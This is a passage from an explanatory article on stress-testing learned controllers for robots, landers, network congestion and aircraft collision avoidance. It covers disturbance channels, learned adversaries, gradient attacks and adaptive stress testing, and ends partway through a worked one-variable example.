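# Stress-testing learned controllers under repeated adversarial perturbation

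## What a stress test of a learned controller consists of

A learned controller is a trained model that repeatedly reads the state of a machine or process and chooses what the machine does next. Such controllers keep legged robots upright and land simulated spacecraft. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), a review, describes training them entirely in simulation as a widely used way to make robots walk; the resulting networks have fewer than 10 million parameters. A stress test disturbs the controller to find out how much it withstands and what happens beyond that point. The disturbance may be a shove, a false sensor reading or a heavier load.

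*Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues, 2023) deals with conventional controllers, which engineers derive from a simplified mathematical model of the machine. The derivation guarantees good behaviour while its assumptions hold, for instance that a drone's motors never reach full power. The paper defines a stress test as one that breaks such an assumption. A learned controller usually has no such derivation, and nobody can tell from its weights which conditions it tolerates, so the tester has to find its limits by experiment.

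### Controller, plant and closed loop

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a testing tool, uses the example of a spacecraft landing on a planet. The plant is the physical or simulated system that the controller acts on, in this case the craft, its engines and the planet's gravity. At each time step the controller receives an observation, which gives the craft's position, angle and angular velocity and whether its landing legs touch the ground. The controller returns an action: fire the main engine, fire the left or right thruster, or do nothing. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and the literature also uses "policy" for the learned controller itself.

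Each action changes the state of the plant, and the changed state produces the next observation. This arrangement is the closed loop. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, write it in a form that separates the controller's part from the tester's. With lightly changed symbols:

$$a_t = \pi(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = h(s_t, a_t, e_t, \omega_t)$$

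Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\pi$ the policy, $a_t$ its action and $e_t$ the disturbance that the tester imposes. The term $\omega_t$ covers variation inside the robot that the tester doesn't control, such as joint friction, delays and sensor noise. Substituting the first equation into the second combines the robot and policy into a single system, which the tester can influence only through $e_t$.

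A controller's actions affect what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's label has no effect on the next photograph. Suppose a landing spacecraft's altimeter briefly reads too high. The controller delays firing the engine, and by the next step the craft is lower and falling faster than it should be. The altimeter may read correctly again by then, but the controller now has to act from the state its delay produced. After enough such steps, no available thrust will stop the craft in time. The controller can also recover, because the next observation reflects the result of a bad action and gives it a chance to correct the error. A tester therefore learns little from a single wrong action and needs to see where the sequence of states ends.

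Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. After each action the simulator issues a reward, a number that grades the step. A run, or episode, lasts from a starting state to a failure or a set end, and the sum of the rewards collected in it is the return. Training adjusts the policy so that the return rises. Liu (2026), in *RecoverFormer*, a simulation study of a humanoid robot that has to keep its balance, writes the quantity to maximise as

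$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

which is the average over runs of the rewards $r_t$, with $T$ = 500 steps (10 seconds) and $\gamma$ = 0.99. The factor $\gamma^t$ makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives after two seconds has about 37% of its face value. Return measures what the designer wrote into the reward, and that may not be safety. Gross and colleagues give the case of a spacecraft whose reward favours a fast landing and whose policy flies it into the ground at high speed.

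### The four choices that define a test

A tester has to choose the channel through which the disturbance enters, the budget that limits it, the schedule on which it arrives and the failure event to watch for. A push test in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates all four choices. In simulation, a four-legged ANYmal robot walks forward over flat ground at 0.4 m/s while horizontal forces act on its body.

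The tester here applies an external force, but can also alter the observation (a false sensor reading), the command (the speed and direction that a user or navigation program orders), the action (the motors execute something other than what the policy chose) or a plant property such as mass, friction or motor strength. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, describes where most of these changes enter within one time step. The tester may replace the true state with a false one, which the policy uses to pick an action. The tester may then alter that action before it moves the plant, whose properties may also have changed.

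A false reading affects the plant only through the action that follows from it, whereas a force moves the plant at once and appears only in later observations. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly treats attacks on observations and attacks on dynamics as separate families. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) also lists rewards among the places where uncertainty can enter, but a tester of a finished controller can ignore them because only training uses the reward, as the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) points out.

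The choice of channels can decide the outcome. Shi and colleagues also attacked a much sturdier controller for the same robot, which had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. They allowed orientation errors of up to 3°, misleading speed commands of up to 0.5 m/s and forces of up to 15 N on the feet. The robot withstood attacks through any single channel but fell when any two were combined.

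The budget is the set of limits on what the tester may choose. In the push test it was 100 N along each horizontal axis. Against the sturdier controller, Shi and colleagues also limited the rate of change to a tenth of the maximum per 0.02-second step, so a disturbance needed 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to full size. A budget can also limit the number of interventions. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019) defines it by how many features of an observation the adversary may alter, how many observations it may alter, and with what probability. The limits should come from the conditions of use. Shi and colleagues note that a force of 10,000 N would flatten a 50 kg robot without revealing anything useful. They based their 3° limit on measurement, since the robot's estimate of its orientation was at times wrong by almost that much on flat indoor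 ground.

The schedule covers the order, spacing and number of the disturbances. Shi and colleagues tried four conventional schedules in the push test: a constant force of random size and direction, a random force every two seconds, a force of maximum size in a random direction every two seconds, and a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds. They then let an adversary, a procedure that picks disturbances to cause failure, choose the forces. Their adversary was a second neural network trained for this purpose, and it could set a new force at every control step in response to what the robot was doing.

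The failure event is the stated outcome that ends a run or makes it count as a failure. In this work, it is a fall or a collision of the robot's base. The four conventional schedules produced no failure in 1,000 trials, but the adversary made the robot fall every time using the same channel and force limit.

### Random, fixed, scaled and worst-case tests

That result is the best reason to keep random and adversarial tests separate. A random test draws disturbances from a distribution and estimates how often the controller fails under it, so it can miss damaging sequences that the distribution almost never produces. Gross and colleagues treat random noise as a special type of adversarial attack, arguing that both expose a policy's sensitivity to particular inputs. That may be adequate for a classifier, but in a closed loop the order of the disturbances matters, and a tester who merged the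 two categories would have taken 1,000 clean trials as evidence about an adversary. Gu and colleagues mix two kinds of category when they list random and adversarial disturbance alongside "internal dynamic shift" and "external disturbance". The last two describe where a disturbance enters, and a tester can choose either one randomly or adversarially.

A fixed standard test applies the same disturbance to every robot so that laboratories can compare results. Weng and colleagues criticize the field for relying for decades on shoves by hand, kicks, hockey sticks and thrown yoga balls, none of which repeats well. They used a pneumatic ram from injury research to strike the humanoid robot Digit 36 times under three controllers. The ram's 6.4 kg impactor repeated its speed to within 0.1 m/s. They left the phase of the robot's step at impact to chance because they think it unfair to force every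 robot into a particular phase, whereas an adversary can wait for the worst moment to strike.

Legged robots do not yet have a finished standard for disturbance rejection testing. The standards organisation ASTM opened a proposal for one in June 2023, *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), explaining that the area had none. ASTM's *Matching Standards Under the Jurisdiction of F45.06 by Status* lists that one proposal and no active standard. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use results from a test conducted under the draft standard, in which a swinging pendulum strikes a four-legged Unitree Go2.

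A scaled perturbation is a fixed pattern that the tester enlarges or shrinks. Mandrioli and colleagues build their tests from a shape, an amplitude factor and a duration factor. Shi and colleagues similarly tested the sturdier controller by taking an attack that toppled the robot with orientation errors of up to 3° and rescaling those errors to at most 2°. The robot then kept its balance, both in simulation and in the laboratory. This showed only that the robot could withstand that particular pattern at 2°, and a different pattern of the same size might still topple it.

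The worst case within a budget covers every pattern. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) formulates it for sensor readings: at each step an adversary may add an error $\delta_t$ to the observation, and a single number $\epsilon$ fixes its strength. The worst case for return is then

$$\min_{\delta_0,\dots,\delta_T} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ for every } t$$

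where the condition means that no component of any reading may be off by more than $\epsilon$. In practice a tester searches for this minimum and seldom knows whether the search has reached it. A successful attack proves that the controller can fail within the budget. An unsuccessful one leaves the matter open.

### Lost performance, failure and recovery

Minimising return, as the formula above does, does not necessarily make the robot fall. Shi and colleagues tried an adversary whose reward was the negative of the controller's. It made the robot track its speed badly and strain its motors, but the robot stayed up. By their account, a fall gives this adversary a reward of zero, which is less than it collects by keeping the robot walking poorly. When they rewarded the adversary for ending the run instead, the robot fell.

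A controller with high return can still fail under perturbation. *ControlHarbor* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents design controllers, compared designs on a simulated two-legged walker under four perturbations. One design matched the return of a policy trained by reinforcement learning but survived none of the perturbations, while a slower design with 69% of that return survived all four. High return and robustness do not always conflict, since one design achieved both on the simulated humanoid.

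Robustness here means maintaining performance under a disturbance, and resilience means regaining it afterwards. A robot can be resilient without being robust. In *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026), researchers kicked a robot on grass hard enough to knock it over, and it stood up and drove on. A test that ended at the first fall would record only a failure. *ADP* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, reports success rate, recovery time and error in tracking the commanded speed separately, so readers can see both properties.

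Papers use "resilience" and "robustness" differently, so a reader has to check each paper's definitions. Gu and colleagues describe robust learning as a way to ensure resilience. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* defines both terms without reference to recovery. It defines resilience as the smallest number of perturbations that causes the greatest loss of return, and robustness as the greatest loss that a given number of perturbations can cause.

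### How hard, how often, and counted as what

Readers need the answers to these three questions for each stress test before they can compare results. The table gives the answers for four push tests. *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) covers one of them, which uses a conventional controller.

| Test | How hard | How often | Counted as what |
|---|---|---|---|
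| Shi and colleagues, adversary | up to 100 N on each axis | a new force at every control step | fall or collision of the base |
| Liu | 50 to 300 N for 0.1 s | one push per run, 200 runs per force | tilt beyond 45°, or no stable stance within 10 s |
| *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* | 80 N upwards for 0.12 s | one push, 15 s into the walk | any part except a foot touching the ground |
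| Weng and colleagues | 6.4 kg impactor at a set speed | one impact per test, 36 in all | fall |

How hard a push is to withstand depends on its duration as well as its force. The four-legged robot in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) withstood sudden shoves of 85 to 100 N and continuous sideways pulls of 25 to 40 N, but the pulls were not necessarily the milder test. For short pushes, impulse (force multiplied by duration) is a better measure than force. The conventional controller survived forward pushes of up to 245 N, or 29 newton-seconds. Liu's strongest push was 30 newton-seconds, and the best of Weng and colleagues' controllers withstood an impactor with a momentum of 26 newton-seconds. These values are close, although the robots differ and an impactor may not transfer exactly the momentum it carries. *Constrained Reinforcement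 Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) also divides the impulse by the robot's weight, which makes large and small machines easier to compare. Its two-legged robot withstood harder pushes from the back and sides than from the front, so test results should include the direction of a push as well as its intensity.

A stress test sets both the number of disturbances within a run and the number of runs. Each of Liu's 200 runs per force contained only one push, so they don't measure how the robot handles a second. The number of runs limits how precisely a test can estimate a success rate. At 150 N, Liu reports a success rate of 85% in one experiment and 93.5% in another for the same unmodified robot. A standard bound that Chen and Weng quote guarantees, at 95% confidence, only that the measured rate is within about 10 percentage points of the true rate for 200 runs, and within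 about 25 for 30 runs.

The same run can pass or fail depending on how a test defines failure. In *LocoWM* (2026), a robot carries a load while testers push it, and a run succeeds if the load stays on. A robot that drops its load but keeps its footing would fail this test and pass Liu's. A robot that catches itself with a hand on the floor fails under the rule that only feet may touch the ground, but could pass Liu's test if its body never tilts past 45° and it stands steadily again within ten seconds.

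## How the most damaging perturbation is found

No adversary can try every sequence of disturbances. If a robot updates its motors 50 times a second, a tester can change the direction of a push 50 times in that second. Even with only eight directions to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible sequences, and random sampling covers almost none of them. Testers therefore use search methods to find damaging disturbances. A gradient attack uses the controller's weights to calculate a harmful false sensor reading. A learned adversary is a second policy that testers train by trial and error to make the controller fail. Adaptive stress testing also learns from simulated runs, but it searches for the failure most likely to occur in use.

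### Gradient attacks on a single observation

A neural network is a formula, so anyone who has its weights can calculate how much the output will change when each input changes slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. Attacks that use it come from image classification, where a tester tries to make a network mislabel a photograph $x$ whose correct label is $y$. A loss function $L(x, y)$ measures how far the network's answer is from that label. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

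$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

The tester runs the network on the photograph, calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and keeps only the signs. Each pixel then moves by the full budget $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The tiny changes add up because they all push the output in the same direction. If an image has 128 pixels that affect the output equally, moving each one in its harmful direction shifts the output 128 times as much as moving just one. With random signs, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is only about 11 times as large (the square root of 128).

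One step works well if the loss rises in nearly a straight line over the distance $\epsilon$, an approximation that gets worse as $\epsilon$ grows. The iterated form, projected gradient descent, takes $N$ smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$x_{n+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x_n + \frac{\epsilon}{N} \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_n, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips each component to within $\epsilon$ of its true value. The search starts from a copy of the input with small random noise added.

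A robot's observation has no correct label, so testers usually substitute the action the policy prefers on the true reading and look for a false reading that moves the policy away from it. This assumes that the preferred action was right and that a different one would do harm. If the policy had preferred a bad action, the attack might help it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a controller can often get about the same return by taking other actions, so a large change in one action may not reduce its return.

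The substitution also causes a problem when actions are continuous, as motor torques are. If the loss is the squared distance from the preferred action, both the loss and its gradient are zero at the true reading, so a single step has no direction to follow. The iterated form avoids this by starting from a random point.

In a simulated navigation task, Zhang and colleagues spread a perturbation budget evenly over everything that a four-wheeled robot observed. The robot strayed towards some hazards but still reached its goal. When they concentrated the same budget on the robot's frontal direction, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal. An attack can target the return more directly by differentiating the critic, a network that reinforcement learning often trains to estimate the return still to come from a given state. The attack tries to lower this estimate, so its effectiveness depends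 on the critic's accuracy.

### Training a second policy to make the first one fail

To train an adversary, the tester freezes the controller and treats it as part of the simulator. The adversary, usually a small neural network, reads the state and outputs a disturbance. The simulator applies the disturbance, the controller responds, and the adversary receives a reward that depends on the result. Over many runs, the training algorithm adjusts the adversary's weights to favour disturbances that led to more reward. The tester doesn't need the controller's weights. Because the reward covers the whole run, the adversary can learn a push that does no damage by itself but leaves the robot badly placed for the next one.

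Shi and colleagues trained the adversary for their four-legged robot to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\right)\right] - \lambda \prod_i \|\theta^i\|_\infty$$

The term $\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ equals 1 at every step until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point at each of those steps. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the adversary's discounted loss totals 100 points if the robot never falls and 50 if it falls after 69 steps.

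An untrained adversary may go through thousands of runs without a single fall and learn nothing from this penalty. The auxiliary reward $r_t^{\text{aux}}$ therefore gives partial credit:

$$r_t^{\text{aux}} = c_1\, g_z + c_2\left(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2\right) + c_3 \sum_j \max\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}} - 1\right)$$

The quantity $g_z$ rises from −1 for a standing robot to 1 for an overturned one. The next term grows as the body rocks faster, and the last one counts any joint torque $\tau_j$ above its limit. Training converged in 240 iterations with the full objective, 650 without the orientation and rocking terms, and 720 without the torque term. The adversary still learned to topple the robot in both reduced versions.

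The final part of the objective is a smoothness penalty. Without it, training tends to produce disturbances that flip between their two extremes (bang-bang control). Real errors in a robot's estimate of its orientation do not often swing from positive to negative like this. In the penalty, $\|\theta^i\|_\infty$ measures the size of the weights in layer $i$ of the adversary's network. The product over all layers is an upper bound on how fast the network's output can change with its input. Keeping this product small makes the adversary produce similar disturbances for similar robot states.

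Arithmetic also explains why an adversary given the controller's own reward with its sign reversed left the robot walking badly but upright. That reward is a sum of terms for following the commanded speed, lifting the feet and limiting motor strain, and it drops below zero when the robot walks badly enough. The adversary then gets a positive reward at every step until a fall ends the run. If bad walking gives it 0.2 points a step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, keeping the robot walking badly indefinitely is worth 20 points, whereas toppling it at once is worth nothing. The robot also stayed up when Shi and colleagues removed the $\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ penalty from their own objective, probably for the same reason. The remaining terms reward rocking and strained motors, and those rewards also stop at a fall.

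### What the adversary found in a four-legged robot

The robot that survived 1,000 conventional pushes and fell to every learned attack ran a deliberately simple controller that could not see the terrain, so an experienced person might also have found its weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. The volunteers could push it with up to 100 N along each axis and override its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded. In their attacks the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds, compared with 1.38 seconds for an adversary that the researchers had limited to five changes a second and prevented from observing the joints. The comparison shows that the weakness is hard to stumble on, but five minutes is a short trial, and more people might find it if they had longer.

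Training with random pushes did not remove the weakness either. Such training is a form of domain randomisation, which varies forces, noise and physical properties in simulation so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. The researchers trained a similar controller under random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. It withstood larger forces than a controller without this training, but an adversary with the same 100 N limit still made it fail.

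To measure the difference, they trained adversaries that received the permitted force range as an input. They then lowered the range step by step until the controller stayed up, and recorded the smallest range that still caused a fall for each of several terrains. The controller trained with random pushes did better than the one trained without them, and a version also trained against an adversary did best. Each recorded value is the limit for one particular adversary. A stronger adversary might cause a fall with less force, so the true threshold may be lower.

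The much sturdier controller from the DARPA competition fell only when the adversary attacked through several channels at once, and the researchers suggest that a well-developed controller's failures in the field also tend to have combined causes. They left external forces out of the test on the physical robot because they couldn't reproduce them accurately. The attack that succeeded at 3° but not at 2° therefore combined adversarial speed and turning commands with false orientation readings. In simulation, an adversary that could perceive the terrain first turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase and then used the stairs to make it fall.

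Conventional controllers can have these weaknesses too. One conventional design, the model predictive controller, repeatedly plans ahead with a mathematical model of the robot. When Shi and colleagues attacked one in simulation, using the same channels and limits, the robot also fell.

A successful adversary can also help train the controller. In one simulated cycle, the researchers trained an adversary that could push the simple controller towards only one side. They retrained the controller against it, then trained another adversary that could push both ways. The robot fell again, mostly when pushed in the direction the first adversary had never used. When retraining the sturdier controller, they replaced the random disturbances with the learned adversary 5% of the time. New adversaries then failed at every orientation limit from 0.1° to 5°, in simulation and on the real robot, even while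 an operator added disturbances by hand. The controller's average error in following commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s on four kinds of terrain.

That is good evidence of improvement but weaker evidence that no attack remains. Each training run settles on one way of attacking. By changing the weights in the auxiliary reward, Shi and colleagues obtained adversaries that made the robot strike its own leg or overload a knee motor instead of falling. They acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

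### Adversaries for network traffic and planetary landing

A congestion controller decides how much data a computer may have in transit across a network. It reads signals such as the round-trip time of its packets, and its decisions change the network queues, which affect the next readings. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained adversaries against two learned congestion controllers, Orca and Canopy, and several classical ones.

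Chen and colleagues also began by reversing the controllers' reward, which favors high link use and short queues. Against Orca and Canopy, the adversary mainly lengthened the queues. Against the classical controllers BBR and Vegas, it reduced link use but also shortened the queues, which might be an ordinary trade-off rather than a real loss. They therefore rewarded the adversary only for reducing link use, and penalized it whenever queueing delay fell below its normal level.

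In one set of tests, the adversary falsified the controller's reading of the shortest round-trip time. Errors of up to 5% had little effect except on BBR, whose link utilization fell by 4.5 percentage points. With errors of up to 50%, utilization fell by 3 points for Canopy, 8 for Orca, 11 for Vegas and 15 for BBR.

In the other set, which the researchers consider more realistic, the adversary changed the capacity of the link itself between 1 and 96 Mbps. Without further restriction, it jumped between the extremes. The researchers then capped the average change per step at 48 Mbps, still about half the range. For each controller, they kept the most damaging capacity trace and replayed it against all six controllers. The table gives the percentage of capacity that each controller used.

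| Controller | Random traces | Trace aimed at it | Worst trace of the six | Target of the worst trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 95.6 | 85.5 | 83.5 | Illinois |
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 | Canopy |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 86.8 | 75.7 | Vegas |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 48.4 | Vegas |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 83.6 | 80.3 | Vegas |
| LP | 85.6 | 75.4 | 56.0 | Canopy |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are more robust because they lost 12 and 7 points on their worst traces, while the classical ones lost between 17 and 30. This conclusion depends on replaying traces aimed at one controller on the others. When each controller is tested only on the trace aimed at it, Cubic loses 8 points, fewer than Orca's 10, and LP loses about as much as Orca. The targeted trace was the most damaging one only for Canopy and Vegas. For the other four controllers, another trace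 within the same limits did more damage, so their own adversaries had not found the worst case. A tester who has several controllers can guard against this with little extra work by replaying every attack on all of them.

The paper attributes the learned controllers' advantage to quick adjustment. They changed the amount of data in transit far more abruptly than the classical designs and followed the available capacity more closely. LP, which aims to give way to other traffic, followed capacity poorly. Its trace raised and lowered capacity in repeated bursts, each of which left some packets in the queue. After several bursts, the accumulated delay crossed a threshold and LP cut its sending sharply, even when capacity was free.

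Chen and colleagues trained Orca further, drawing 20% of the additional training from adversarial traces. Orca's link utilization on an adversarial trace rose from 85.5% to 91.7%, but its average queueing delay on ordinary synthetic traces rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado et al., 2026) reports a similar trade-off for a simulated lunar lander. The lander trained first in undisturbed conditions and then under random disturbances. It then faced a trained adversary that could apply an outside force, misalign the thrust and make the engine less efficient. The adversary had to stay within the limits of the random training and could change each disturbance only by small increments. It still made landings markedly less precise, even though the lander's observations included the current disturbances. After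 the lander and adversary took turns training for further rounds, the lander coped better with strong disturbances but lost some precision in mild ones.

The adversary's only reward was the lander's final distance from the landing pad. The adversary therefore gained nothing by prolonging a poor descent, as it could with a reversed reward. The reward also left out speed, so a high-speed crash into the centre of the pad would count as a complete failure for the adversary. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues call the work preliminary, and their simulation treats the lander as a single point with no orientation.

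### Adaptive stress testing and the ACAS X trials

For an aircraft, engineers also need to know which failures they are likely to meet. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, start from a probability model of the disturbances, written $p(x \mid s)$ for disturbance $x$ in state $s$. They then search for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. The search receives this reward:

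$$R(s, x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

The miss distance $d$ measures how close the run came to failing, which guides the search before it has found any failure. Assuming that the disturbances are independent from step to step, the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so adding up the rewards ranks sequences by probability. If $R_E$ is large enough, the search first looks for any failure and then for a more likely one.

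Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. ACAS X is not a neural network, but the method needs no knowledge of the system's internals. The failure event was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after a five-second delay, and the search controlled how they flew the rest of the time.

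The search cannot access the software's internal state, so it controls the simulator through its random-number generator. The same sequence of seeds, the numbers that start the generator, reproduces the same flight. The search builds a tree of these sequences. It returns most often to branches that scored well or that it has seldom tried, adds a new seed at the end, and completes the flight at random to estimate how promising the branch is.

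The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. The starting positions already favoured conflicts, so these are not rates for real traffic. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none. In one near collision that the search found, one aircraft was told to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot reacted, so it started climbing from below the other one. In another, three aircraft each received conflicting coordination messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of that problem and were working on it.

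The method can also compare two systems by searching for encounters in which one fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions in each direction. They found encounters in which only ACAS X failed from 10 of them, and encounters in which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed from 22.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They defined a failure as straying more than 10 metres from the centre line. In 400 random simulations, the aircraft was never much more than a metre off the line after 20 seconds. Each image had 128 pixels, far too many for the search to set separately at every step, so they used a verification tool to calculate, for a given limit on pixel changes, the image that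 would turn the rudder command furthest to one side. The search then had to choose only a limit and a side for each image.

The search found a way to steer the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps when pixels could change by 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, but found no failure at 0.027. At 0.040 the attack took only 11 steps. This stronger attack was more probable under the model because it needed fewer disturbances, even though each was less likely. The search doesn't always find the most probable failure. At a limit of 0.035, Julian and colleagues obtained a much less probable failure when they let it choose among six disturbance levels instead of two, although the six included the original two.

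### The objection that such adversaries are unrealistic

A tester who can apply any perturbation can make almost any controller fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into a driver's lane at the last moment. The driver can't avoid the collision, so engineers learn nothing about the driver from it. If an adversary's attacks are all like this, engineers may spend their time on events that will never happen.

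Adaptive stress testing ranks failures by probability, so the ranking is only as good as the probability model. The simulated pilots in the ACAS X study did not receive the early traffic alerts that real pilots get, so the model overestimated the probability of sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft. Assuming that time steps are independent can instead make a failure look too unlikely. If a sensor reads 2° too high for ten seconds, the error has a single cause, but the model treats it as hundreds of separate coincidences and rates the failure as almost impossible. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues similarly note that real disturbances during a landing often persist and change together.

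Limits on size and rate of change rule out the crudest attacks. Shi and colleagues justify their limit best, because they based the 3° figure on measured errors, which grow on slippery ground or when something disturbs the robot. Still, a sequence can be unlikely even if every value in it is ordinary. There is no reason to expect estimation errors to occur in exactly the order an adversary would choose, or to do so just as the speed commands also become adversarial. The attack on the real robot shows that this failure can happen within plausible limits, but not how often it would.

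Another reply is to count only failures for which the controller is to blame. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, criticise earlier driving studies in which the adversary rammed the test car from behind or walked pedestrians into its path. Their own adversary drove ahead of the test car on a straight simulated motorway, with limits on its speed, acceleration and braking. A test car that keeps a safe distance should be able to avoid hitting it, so any crash counts as the controller's failure.

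Kuutti and colleagues tested two neural networks, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. Neither had crashed in earlier ten-hour tests with hand-written manoeuvres, and the imitation learner had looked safer because it never came closer than 1.7 seconds behind the car in front, against 1.1 seconds for the reinforcement learner. The adversary reversed that ranking, causing 11,227 collisions in 50,000 runs against the imitation learner and 16 in as many runs against the reinforcement learner, which crashed only when the lead car drove at speeds outside those used in training. The results differ from the earlier ones partly because the networks were tested for longer, since the adversary needed an average of at least 245 runs of up to five minutes each to cause its first collision. But the crashes also showed that the imitation learner kept accelerating to close any gap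 longer than two seconds, even while the car ahead was braking.

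## Repeated perturbation within one run

A push that is harmless alone can contribute to a failure when others follow, because the plant's state carries over from one push to the next. For example, a robot may still be rocking from one shove when the next one lands. How much this matters depends on how quickly the plant drifts away when disturbed, how strong its motors are and how much time the controller has between pushes. A plant with a single state variable shows all these effects, and its exact limits can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

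### A plant with one state variable

Let $x$ be how far a pole leans to the right. At each step,

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t + w_t$$

where $w_t$ is the push and $u_t$ is the controller's correction. Without a correction, the lean grows by 20% a step. The controller observes $x$ exactly and tries to set $u = -1.2x$, which would bring the pole upright in one step, but its motor cannot deliver a correction larger than 1 in either direction. The pole starts at $x = 0$, and the run fails when $x$ exceeds 5. Control can't bring the pole back from beyond that point. At $x = 5$ the lean would grow to 6, and the largest possible correction only returns it to 5. From any larger lean, it keeps growing.

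The limit on the motor, known as actuator saturation, is common in real machines because actuators are expensive, so designers choose the smallest ones that will do the job. Mandrioli and colleagues call it arguably the most common reason why the linear models behind conventional controllers stop being accurate. In the tests they generated for a drone, an electric motor and an aircraft, the actuators spent from 0 to 95% of the time at their limits.

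A single push of size $w$ moves the pole to $x = w$. If $w$ is less than 5, the controller brings the pole back, slowly at first and then faster. It needs nine steps after a push of 4. If $w$ is exactly 5, the pole stays where it is, so the run survives any single push of up to 5.

Now suppose that the same push arrives at every step. The controller can cancel the effect of the first push completely if $1.2w \le 1$, that is, if $w$ is at most 0.833. Every later push then starts from zero, and the lean never exceeds $w$. With a larger push, a remainder of $1.2w - 1$ is still there when the second push lands. The motor is already working at its limit, so the remainder keeps growing. After $n$ pushes,

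$$x_n = 5(1 - w) + (6w - 5)\cdot 1.2^{\,n-1}$$

When $w$ exceeds 0.833, the factor $6w - 5$ is positive and the lean grows until the run fails. The controller can therefore withstand a single push six times as large as the largest push it can withstand at every step.

| Size of the push at every step | Remainder when the second push lands | Pushes to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 |
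| 0.9 | 0.08 | 15 |
| 0.84 | 0.008 | 27 |
| 0.833 or less | 0 | never |

These numbers resemble a fatigue curve, which shows how many load cycles a metal part withstands at each load. Some metals also have a load below which they last indefinitely. However, the pole recovers when left alone, while a metal part near the end of its fatigue life stays damaged. After nine pushes of size 1, the pole leans at 4.3 and the next push will make it fail, but eleven steps without a push return it exactly to zero, and it can then take another nine. This recovery is one reason to be careful with Miner's rule, which fatigue engineers use to add up damage from successive loads.

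### The spacing and direction of pushes

If a push arrives only once every $k$ steps, the controller has $k$ corrections in which to remove its effect. Using the motor's full strength each time, it leaves a remainder of

$$1.2^k w - \left(1 + 1.2 + \dots + 1.2^{k-1}\right) = 1.2^k w - 5\left(1.2^k - 1\right)$$

If this is zero or less, the pole is upright again when the next push lands. Solving for $w$ gives the largest push that the controller can withstand indefinitely:

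$$w_{\max}(k) = 5\left(1 - 1.2^{-k}\right)$$

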